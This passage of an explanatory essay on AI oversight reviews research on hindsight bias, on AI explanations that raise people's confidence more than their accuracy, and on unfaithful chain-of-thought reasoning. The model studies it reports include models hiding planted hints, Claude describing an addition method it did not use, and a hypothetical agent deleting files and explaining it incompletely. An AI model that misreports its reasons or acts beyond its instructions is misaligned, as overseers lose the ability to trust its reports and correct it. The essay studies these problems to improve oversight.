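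In a preregistered study also called *Hindsight Bias*, a Brazilian team (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. When they pooled all the comparisons in an exploratory analysis, they got d = 0.12, which corresponds to about 53 percent. A sample of 431 should usually reveal an effect as large as the one Chen and colleagues found, so bad luck does not explain the different results very well. Differences in the populations, translations or procedures might explain them.

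A replication record for Fischhoff's paper lists another failed replication, Pinto (2024). It may not be independent of the Brazilian study, since both added a test of depressive symptoms and their main results are worded almost identically.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have produced conflicting results on whether expertise reduces hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's 1991 meta-analysis found less of the bias among experts. Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis, which included more studies and defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and the bias. Experience therefore may not protect overseers. Hindsight bias is probably real, because it has appeared in many settings, but its size in any particular one is hard to predict.

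### Why the past comes to look foreseeable

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components. The first is memory distortion, or "I said it would happen". An engineer might remember rating a failure as more likely than they did in their written forecast. The second is inevitability, or "it had to happen", such as the belief that a model with that training was bound to fail. The third is foreseeability, or "I knew it would happen". This is a belief about the engineer's own ability, so it is the component most likely to inflate confidence in the next forecast. One set of experiments suggests that the three can occur separately, though Roese and Vohs call the evidence sparse.

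Some researchers trace memory distortion mainly to the way people absorb new information. Learning an outcome strengthens the memories that fit it but not those that conflict with it. In one study, people learned that a company's stock had gone up or down, and most of the thoughts that came to mind fitted that result.

Past events seem inevitable mainly because people have made sense of them, and a better story produces more hindsight bias. Surprising outcomes can also increase the bias, but only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. This often happens in investigations of AI incidents, when a system does something startling, investigators find a cause, and the action starts to look obvious.

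A detailed story can be convincing and still be wrong. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, a later essay by Fischhoff, points out that a narrative is a chain of fairly independent links, and each added link makes the whole less likely to be true. If a story has five independent links, each 90 percent likely to be right, the whole story is only about 59 percent likely to be right.

People also simplify causes when they look back. Roese and Vohs cite Robyn Dawes's argument that people thinking about the future understand that many causes can combine to produce many outcomes. When they think about the past, they focus on the one outcome that occurred and look for what led to it, so they give little weight to chance.

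How foreseeable an event seems in hindsight depends partly on how easily an explanation comes to mind, because people tend to mistake ease for certainty. It also depends on their desire to see the world as orderly and themselves as competent. After a failure, those who were in control tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say that they knew it would happen. If this pattern holds for AI, we should expect a developer to call an incident unforeseeable and the developer's critics to call it obvious, however predictable it really was.

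### The effect of explaining

Explaining an event can make it seem more likely even if it never happened, which is called the explanation effect. In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues had people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explain some event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide. Some knew from the start that the event was hypothetical, and others believed it was real until the researchers told them otherwise. Both groups later rated the event they had explained as more likely. They had no outcome to learn from, so explaining the event must have changed their judgment.

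The effect can also persist after the evidence is discredited. Munnich and colleagues describe a 1980 study by Anderson and colleagues in which people explained data that linked risk-taking to either good or bad results for firefighters. The researchers then told them the data were fake, but people still believed in the link they had explained. In a 1991 review, Derek Koehler proposed that this happens because people have to treat a claim as true for a while to explain it, which affects how they see the problem and weigh the evidence, and what further evidence they look for.

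Overseers often receive an explanation instead of producing one, for example when they ask a model why it did something. Munnich and colleagues discuss two studies that suggest receiving an explanation can also have a strong effect. In one, Wong gave people the results of 12 studies of teaching methods, some of them reversed, and the results seemed more obvious when they came with an explanation. In the other, Maguire and colleagues asked people to imagine someone who overslept on the day of an important meeting. People who read that a power cut had stopped the alarm found the oversleeping less surprising than people who had to think of a reason themselves.

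Neither study asked people to forecast anything, so Munnich and colleagues tested whether explanations also make a result seem more likely to recur. They described four published studies, on topics such as television and language delay, to 112 online workers in one experiment and 166 psychology students in another. One group explained why the actual result might occur, without knowing it was the actual result. A second group learned the result and explained it, and a third learned the result and read a ready-made explanation. Everyone then explained how the study could have turned out differently, and rated how surprising the actual result was and how likely it was to recur in a repeat of the study.

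Only one of the eight comparisons of predicted recurrence (four studies in each of the two experiments) showed a significant difference. That was for the study on changing answers on a test, where students who didn't know the result rated its chance of recurring at 2.64 on a five-point scale, students who had read an explanation at 2.78, and students who had explained the result themselves at 3.19. Results with ready-made explanations did not seem more repeatable than results people had explained for themselves.

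The design may have hidden an effect. Munnich and colleagues suspect that explaining a different result removed the bias before people gave their ratings. The group that didn't know the result had also explained why it might occur, so if explaining makes a result seem more likely, it would have raised that group's ratings too. The experiments are therefore a reason not to assume that every explanation inflates forecasts, but they are weaker evidence about overseers who read a single explanation and never consider another outcome.

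### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). Asking them to explain how things could have turned out differently helps more. When Slovic and Fischhoff had participants do this for experimental results, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

Doctors show the same pattern. In a 1988 study that Roese and Vohs describe, doctors read a patient's symptoms and learned which of several diagnoses had proved correct. Those who also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than the others. For an AI incident, the equivalent is to write down why the same log could have ended with the agent asking for permission or with an error message.

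Listing more thoughts about a different outcome can make that outcome seem less likely. In a 2002 study by Sanna and colleagues on the war between the British and the Gurkhas, people who listed two such thoughts came to see the different outcome as more likely, but people who had to list ten came to see it as less likely. Ten thoughts are hard to produce, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the alternative was unlikely. The effect disappeared in a related study that encouraged people to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

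Roese and Vohs therefore recommend no more than two or three alternatives. Most of the experiments they cite for this are by Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and their coworkers, so I would treat the exact number as a rule of thumb.

 

The kind of alternative people imagine also matters. According to Roese and Vohs, thinking that an athlete might have won tends to make her defeat look less inevitable, but thinking that she would have won if she had trained harder can make it look more inevitable, because it supplies a satisfying cause. The thought that an agent would have asked first if the instructions had been clearer also supplies a cause. It may be true, but it can leave overseers feeling that anyone who read the instructions should have known what would happen.

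Fischhoff also recommends going back to the original records, such as the messages that reached the Pearl Harbor command before the attack. He mentions Douglas Freeman, a biographer of Robert E. Lee, who tried not to learn about later events while writing about any given period. Investigators of AI incidents can do something similar fairly easily by cutting the log just before the agent's bad action and asking colleagues who haven't heard about the incident what they expect next. If most of them expect something harmless, the action was not obvious from the log.

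Writing down a forecast may not change how expected a result seems afterward. Scientists who preregister a study record their predictions and planned analysis before they see the results, and many of them have assumed that this protects them from hindsight bias. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* (2026) with 351 people presenting posters at conferences. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that preregistration had almost no correlation with how expected the presenters said their results were (r = −0.01). Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. Their test isn't decisive, because it relied on what presenters said about their own results, and scientists who preregister may differ from those who don't. A written forecast is still useful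 because other people can compare it with what happened, whatever its author remembers.

### From the last incident to the next one

Hindsight bias is a mistake about the past, and it causes false confidence in oversight only if it affects what people expect next. Roese and Vohs cite several studies that suggest it does. In the most direct one, Petrocelli and Sherman used a procedure that encouraged hindsight bias about bets on horse races. People who went through it were more confident about similar future bets and more willing to make them.

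In another study, by Bradfield and Wells, people watched a video about a couple, learned that one partner had had an affair, and guessed which one. Those who were told they had guessed correctly later rated themselves as better at understanding people in general. A random guess would be right half the time, so one correct guess was poor evidence of such a skill. But these people had made their guess before learning the answer, so the study is relevant to hindsight bias only if guessing correctly made them feel that they had known all along. A third study found that investment bankers with more hindsight bias earned less, though the difference in earnings may have other causes.

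Fischhoff's essay recounts that Londoners during the Second World War similarly developed elaborate theories about where German bombers were aiming, and used them to decide when to take cover. When someone later divided the city into small areas and counted the hits in each, the counts were almost exactly what chance would produce. So although the theories seemed to explain past bombings, they could not have helped anyone avoid the next one.

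Hindsight can make overseers too cautious or too confident, depending on what they are forecasting. If they overestimate the chance that an agent will repeat a failure, they will be too cautious about that failure, which is usually the safer mistake. If the agent did well in a test and they come to see its success as inevitable, they will be too confident. They may also be too confident about other kinds of failure if they believe they could have foreseen the last one and so expect to foresee the next.

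Chen and colleagues' replication is good evidence that people who know a result overestimate its chance of recurring, although Munnich and colleagues mostly failed to find this effect. There is less evidence that hindsight makes people overrate their ability to foresee different events, and it comes mainly from the studies of bets and guesses. This second claim is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it on people who oversee complex systems and have to forecast failures they have never seen.

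## Do explanations of AI decisions make people more confident than accurate?

People can overrate how well they understand something even when knowing the outcome hasn't misled them. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of how 48 things work, including zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. After rating every item, they wrote a step-by-step causal account of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before.

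People often think they understand how things work better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. General overconfidence doesn't fully explain it, because people overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, movie plots or how to cook pasta. Later studies found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker, who may ask "How does this work?" when they want instructions rather than an explanation of short-range radio. Similarly, an overseer who has used a model every day for a year may know how to get good work out of it but not why it behaves as it does.

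Writing an explanation made Rozenblit and Keil's participants less confident that they understood a mechanism. This is compatible with the explanation effect, in which explaining an event makes it seem more likely, because judging how well you understand a mechanism is different from judging the odds of an event. But overseers who read someone else's explanation don't make the attempt that lowered the participants' confidence. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people may overestimate their understanding even more when they mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one. The paper offers this as an argument, and experiments on AI explanations have produced more mixed results.

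### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Agreement, which they often call reliance, is how often people follow the system's recommendations. Accuracy is how often their final decisions are right. A reviewer may distrust an AI but follow it for lack of time, or trust it but overrule it on a question they know well. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that explanations should produce the right amount of trust, since people with too little ignore good advice and those with too much miss errors.

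More agreement can raise accuracy even if nobody gets better at spotting errors. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the AI is right with probability p. If a reviewer follows correct recommendations at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, the reviewer's accuracy is

pa + (1 − p)(1 − b).

An explanation that raises reviewers' agreement with both right and wrong recommendations by d changes their accuracy by (2p − 1)d, where p is the share of the AI's recommendations that are right. With an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, raising agreement by 10 percentage points adds 4 points of accuracy, even though reviewers accept more wrong answers. Researchers therefore have to report agreement with right and wrong recommendations separately to show whether an explanation helped people tell them apart.

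### Following the AI when it is wrong

Maria De-Arteaga, one of the researchers behind a University of Texas study, says in Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* that explanations don't lead people to better or fairer decisions. The study, *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022), recruited 600 people online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each biography described a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer each time and was right in 8 of the 14 cases.

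One group saw only the recommendations. The other two also saw the most influential words highlighted, which were job-related for one group (such as "research") and associated with gender for the other (such as "husband"). People who saw the gendered words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw the job-related ones, apparently because they suspected bias. But their overrides were no more accurate, and neither kind of explanation changed overall accuracy. The researchers had used simple models so that the highlighting would reflect what really drove the recommendations, but an accurate explanation of why the AI answered "teacher" still didn't help people judge whether that answer was right.

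Written explanations had a similar effect in an experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). The 320 participants each made 20 judgments about either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. All saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 67 to 76 percent of the time. Some also read the model's explanations, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

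People followed the AI significantly more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but they were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones. Explanations meant to be extremely persuasive had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Explanations did not measurably change how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. But participants learned the correct answer after every judgment, and this feedback, which few overseers get so quickly, may have kept them from becoming overconfident.

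In a field experiment with MIT Solve, a platform that funds social-impact projects, 228 people made 3,002 decisions on 48 real proposals about global health. They worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendations, or with its recommendations and reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reported that explanations had led evaluators to follow the AI's wrong rejections. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues described earlier versions of the research in two 2025 papers, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* and *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*.

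On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons, but the reasons did not improve their decisions. On objective criteria, reasons made no significant difference to how often they followed it. This may be because screeners can check for themselves whether a proposal meets a factual requirement, but have less to check a judgment of quality against. The effects were similar for the 72 experts and the 156 community screeners.

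The finding about wrong rejections became stronger between versions. The second 2025 paper reports only that explanations "may increase rejection of high-potential unconventional solutions", but the version Wright quotes reports that they substantially increase wrong rejections. A rejection counted as wrong if an independent expert panel disagreed with it. The panel could be mistaken too, since nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded.

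The clearest evidence that explanations can make people more confident than accurate comes from a study of skin lesions published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that a wrong AI diagnosis lowered lay participants' accuracy by 14.6 percent on its own and by 21.1 percent with a written explanation. The explanation also often raised their confidence, even when their answer was wrong. When the AI was right, a diagnosis with an explanation helped them more than a diagnosis alone.

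Primary care physicians in the same study were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 25.8 percent with the AI's diagnosis alone and by 17.7 percent with an explanation added, but the difference was not statistically significant. With explanations, their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which credits the experiments to Xu and colleagues, concludes that deference to AI depends on the user and the task and is not inevitable.

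### Explanations that explain nothing

If the mere presence of an explanation reassures people, an uninformative one should too. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which people reported similar levels of trust whether their explanations were real or contained no information about the AI. This result concerns trust and doesn't show how the explanations affected accuracy.

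*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested both confidence and accuracy, but with AI judges instead of people. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, read a simpler program's forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use. In some conditions they also read a short explanation of which inputs had driven the forecast. The same two models wrote the explanations and made all 2,730 judgments. Both are well behind the best models of late 2026.

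In one experiment, the judges estimated how far off each forecast was with no explanation, with the correct explanation, or with an irrelevant one written for a different week, which served as the control. Judges with no explanation were right 45.0 percent of the time and rated their confidence at 3.81 out of 5. With the correct explanation the figures were 47.9 percent and 3.95, and with the irrelevant one they were 45.8 percent and 3.90. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

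Lukassen and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that the presence of text raises confidence whatever its content. The irrelevant explanation raised confidence by only 0.09 points, which fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). In another of their experiments, adding an explanation to the numbers it summarized did not significantly raise confidence.

Another experiment gave a stronger result. The researchers corrupted some of the inputs so that past electricity use looked too low for winter or too high for summer, which made the forecasts misleading. The judges then had to say whether each forecast was reliable.

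| Inputs to the forecast | Flagged as unreliable, without explanation | Flagged as unreliable, with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Corrupted | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Explanations halved the share of bad forecasts that the judges caught. The models that wrote the explanations had described the corrupted inputs as if they made sense, although a reader who knew about winter heating might have found them odd. But false alarms fell by an even larger proportion, so the explanations seem to have made the judges more willing to accept any forecast, without making them much worse at telling good forecasts from bad. An overseer who has to catch rare failures would still be worse off, but might recover much of the loss by raising alarms more readily.

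### When an explanation makes checking easier

Explanations do sometimes help. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews experiments in which people and AI together outperformed either alone, along with many in which explanations encouraged people to follow bad advice. The paper argues that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. If an AI only names the exit from a maze, a reader has to solve the maze to check it. If the AI also draws the path, the reader can check that it doesn't cross a wall, which is much faster.

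The highlighted words in the biographies showed what had influenced the AI, but readers still had to decide for themselves whether the person was a professor. Most decisions are more like judging the biographies than solving the maze, which may be why explanations so often fail to improve accuracy.

The best evidence in favor of explanations involves experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. That is about one and a half more correct diagnoses per radiologist.

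Better advice may account for part of this. GPT-4 got 80 percent of the cases right when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it didn't. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only cases where the advice was equally good in every format, but this also removed cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

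Seeing GPT-4's reasoning did not make the radiologists noticeably easier to mislead. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, they followed it about 30 percent of the time, about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. A third format listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. Radiologists who saw that list followed a wrong first choice 63 to 80 percent of the time.

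Lay people can benefit from explanations too. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, when readers of radiology reports and the AI had both got a task wrong, the readers moved toward the correct answer after seeing the AI's explanation for its wrong one. People may sometimes find it easier to spot a flawed explanation than a wrong answer.

Another approach is to make people compare alternatives. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. They were more accurate and their trust was better calibrated than when they saw a single prediction. The result fits the finding that considering other outcomes reduces hindsight bias, but the experiment had only ten participants.

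### From single decisions to future conduct

In nearly all these experiments, people judged whether an AI's answer was right in the case at hand, not how the AI would behave in new cases. Misjudging single answers could still distort forecasts based on the record of past mistakes. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and reviewers catch 10 of the errors. If explanations make the reviewers more agreeable and they catch only five, the recorded error rate will be 5 percent instead of 10. An overseer who relies on that record will underestimate future errors, even without having read an explanation.

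It is less clear whether explanations of past cases also affect confidence about new ones. Lukassen and colleagues gave their AI judges five past weeks with the true results, then asked about the forecast for a new week that came with no explanation. Judges who had read explanations of the past weeks were right 40.5 percent of the time, compared with 36.4 percent for the others, but the difference was not significant. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.57. In this experiment, the explanations did not clearly improve accuracy on the new case or create false confidence about it. Human overseers might react differently, particularly after a dramatic incident with a satisfying explanation.

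The contrast between physicians and lay people is also hard to apply to AI oversight. The physicians could compare an explanation with what they already knew about skin disease. An overseer, even one who is an expert in AI, may have seen a new model act in only a few of the situations it will face, and so has much less to compare an explanation with. When overseers forecast how a model will act in unfamiliar situations, they may be more like the lay participants.

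## Do AI systems report the real causes of their behavior?

Readers can judge whether a model's explanation makes sense, but they can't tell whether it is true just by reading it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Researchers often confuse the two. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, as when a judge reads an explanation of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and mistakenly believes it shows how the model reached its prediction.

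Nobody can check faithfulness directly, because that would require a readable record of the model's real reasoning, and its activations are only long lists of numbers. Human ratings don't solve the problem, since anyone who understood the model well enough to rate its explanations wouldn't need them. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool, although it reveals nothing about how the model reasons. Similarly, the radiologists who did better after reading GPT-4's reasoning may have benefited even if it was unfaithful.

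Researchers therefore test what an explanation implies, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they renamed the parameters in Gemma's script. These tests are better at showing that an explanation is false than that it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, instead of judging it simply faithful or unfaithful.

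### Early tests of input scores

Some of the first tests checked the scores used to show which inputs mattered. If the scores are accurate, deleting the highest-scoring words should change the model's decision, and deleting the lowest-scoring words should not.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran a more basic test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its label. They replaced the model's trained weights with random ones, destroying what it had learned, and made the maps again. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not have been explaining what the model had learned. The maps from other methods did change, but a map that changes with the weights can still be wrong.

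Binder and colleagues argued in 2023 that tests of this kind can favor noisy maps. In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that popular scoring methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model would respond to a changed input.

### Planting a hint

Language models can state their reasons in words, which allows a different test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's explanation admits this. The result is a disclosure rate:

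disclosure rate = switched answers whose explanation credits the hint / all switched answers.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their hints was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). This and similar hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for the biased answers, and only one mentioned the hint.

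Those models came before reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

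Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights and got higher rates, from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The size of the model made little difference, but the kind of hint and the way of judging disclosure made a large one:

| Hint | Switched answers | Disclosed, according to one AI judge | Disclosed, according to keywords and three AI judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
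| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two figures for the professor differ because the keyword search counted any mention of the professor's opinion, whereas the single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often then argued as if they had reached the answer on their own. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8 percent in this study, almost twice what Anthropic had found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and updates to the model may explain the difference. A disclosure rate therefore describes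 a model under a particular test, and overseers shouldn't expect it to hold elsewhere.

The lowest rate in the table, 35.5 percent, may also be partly an artifact of answers that switched by chance. A sixth kind of hint, which moved the hinted answer to the top of the list, switched only 186 answers. If about as many answers would have switched by chance under any hint, then about 186 of the 650 switches in the first row had no hidden cause to disclose, and the disclosure rate for the rest could be about 50 percent.

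Overseers who see only the model's final reply learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in 87.5 percent of their chains of thought, compared with 28.6 percent of their final replies. Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but they were instructed to give a single answer, so some replies may have been too short to include reasons.

A low disclosure rate means that silence about a hint is weak evidence that the hint had no effect. Suppose that a hint sways 30 percent of a model's answers, that the model discloses this 25 percent of the time, and that it never credits a hint that had no effect. If its reasoning doesn't credit the hint, the probability that the hint swayed the answer is still

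(0.30 × 0.75) / (0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70) ≈ 0.24,

or 24 percent, not much less than the 30 percent the overseer started with. At a disclosure rate of 70 percent, it would be about 11 percent. An overseer who takes silence as reassurance will be too confident in both cases, but much more so in the first.

### Reversing an ordinary question

Few real users plant misleading hints, so these rates don't measure how often models misreport their reasons in normal use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for false reasoning in answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of factual yes-or-no questions, each comparing two things. The questions in a pair differ only in the order of the two things, so the right answer to one is yes and to the other is no. Each of fifteen models answered every question ten times.

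One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river is south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no, on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 99 percent of the time to the first and 63 percent of the time to the second. Either argument might satisfy someone who read it alone, and the contradiction appears only when someone asks both questions.

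Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did much worse on one version than the other and its errors matched an overall bias toward yes or no on that type of question. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

Reversing a question might also change which facts a model recalls, in which case its reasoning could be wrong but still be the real basis for its answer. In the typical model, only the facts changed in about half of the unfaithful pairs, so imperfect recall may explain some of them. It can't explain the 18 percent in which the model cited the same facts but argued differently. The researchers also found traces of the bias in models' activations before the reasoning began.

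Claude 3.7 Sonnet did very well on this test and badly on Anthropic's, but the two results are compatible. Anthropic counted only answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs of questions, most of which may have had no hidden influence to report. Undisclosed influences can be rare across all of a model's answers even if the model fails to disclose most of the influences that do occur. The low rate of undisclosed influence is reassuring to an overseer about ordinary factual questions. The low disclosure rate matters more after an incident, when the overseer already knows that something unusual influenced the model.

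Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is often more useful for discounting a model's output than for certifying it. An overseer has a reason to reject an answer if the argument for it is bad, but can't tell from a good argument whether it produced the answer.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Hint experiments reveal one cause of an answer but not the rest of the process. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied that process by mapping how features inside a model influence one another and its output. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

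The model's internal activity followed two paths at once. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60 and estimated the answer as roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

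The researchers attribute the mismatch to training. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but it learned to do mental addition because training strengthened whatever produced right answers, and nothing required the explanation to match the method.

The two accounts also imply different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, which is too low. A model with a poor estimate of the sum's size could get 85 or 105. An overseer who believed the self-explanation would look for the wrong pattern of errors, even though the explanation describes a correct way to add.

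The tracing method uses a simplified substitute for the model, and the researchers report that it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They checked their findings by suppressing or activating features and observing how the output changed, so their account is better supported than the model's own. The example is also limited to a sum that Claude did without written steps and explained afterwards. If Claude had written "carry the 1" before giving its answer, that step might have contributed to the result.

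### People's reports of their own reasons

People also give false accounts of why they did things. The classic review is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. 12 percent chose the pair on the far left and 40 percent chose the pair on the far right. No one mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when asked. Qwen3-8B made a similar mistake about why it chose *Phineas and Ferb*. Its explanation was the show's popularity, but the show's place in the list had mattered.

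Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment that closely resembles a planted-hint test. The psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Many then quickly solved the problem by turning a cord into a pendulum, but fewer than a third said the hint had helped them, even after persistent questioning.

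Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behavior mostly by applying general beliefs about what causes such behavior. As evidence, they pointed out that outsiders who only read about a situation often guess the same reasons that participants give. Claude's explanation of how it adds has a similar flaw, because it describes how people usually add.

Other psychologists thought this conclusion was too sweeping. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report their thoughts accurately if they speak while working on a problem, but that their reports become unreliable when they have to reconstruct their reasons later. This suggests that overseers should trust a model's chain of thought more than an explanation they request afterwards. But a model may produce either kind of text quite differently from the way people do, so the comparison is only suggestive.

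### Omissions and false accounts

An explanation that leaves out a cause is different from one that gives a wrong cause. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 was false. But a model that switches to C after a professor's hint and then writes a good argument for C may only have left out the hint's role. The hint may have drawn the model's attention to C, and the argument may then have determined its answer.

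In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests confuse the two. They took chains of thought that failed a hint test and replaced each with an ellipsis. If the answer then changed, the written reasoning had mattered. The answer changed for more than 20 percent of these chains in many settings, and for 60 percent in one. They also found that unmentioned hints affected the answer partly by changing what the models wrote.

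A chain of thought that omits a hint can still affect the model's answer, but that doesn't make the text safe to rely on. A one-sided argument can determine an answer and still leave out why the model argued for that side. An older test also can't establish whether the text gives the model's real reasons. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes cutting a chain of thought off after each sentence to see whether the model would already give the same answer. If it would, the later sentences probably did not affect the answer, though they could still describe the model's reasons correctly.

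Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many answers to each question, on the theory that a model that merely omits a hint will eventually mention it. With the professor hint, a small version of Gemma had a chance of close to 90 percent of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 samples. But if each sample had only a 13 percent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

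So a model can pass this test and still leave the hint out of most of its answers. Two other models had less than a 50 percent chance of mentioning the hint, and extra samples made little difference when the researchers hid it in data tags or visual marks. Repeated sampling can find some hidden causes with little effort, but if it finds none, overseers can't conclude that none exist.

Incomplete and false explanations lead to different mistakes. Suppose an agent deletes files partly because of an ambiguous instruction and partly because training rewarded it for finishing quickly. If its explanation mentions only the instruction, engineers who rewrite the instruction will fix part of the problem and may wrongly think they have fixed all of it. If it instead cites a software error that had no effect, fixing that error won't prevent the deletions. Overseers can often tell which kind of explanation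 they have by removing the stated cause and running the model again. If the behavior doesn't change, the explanation was probably false, although the stated cause may have been real if another cause was enough by itself. If the behavior becomes rarer but doesn't stop, the explanation was probably incomplete.

### When a task requires written reasoning

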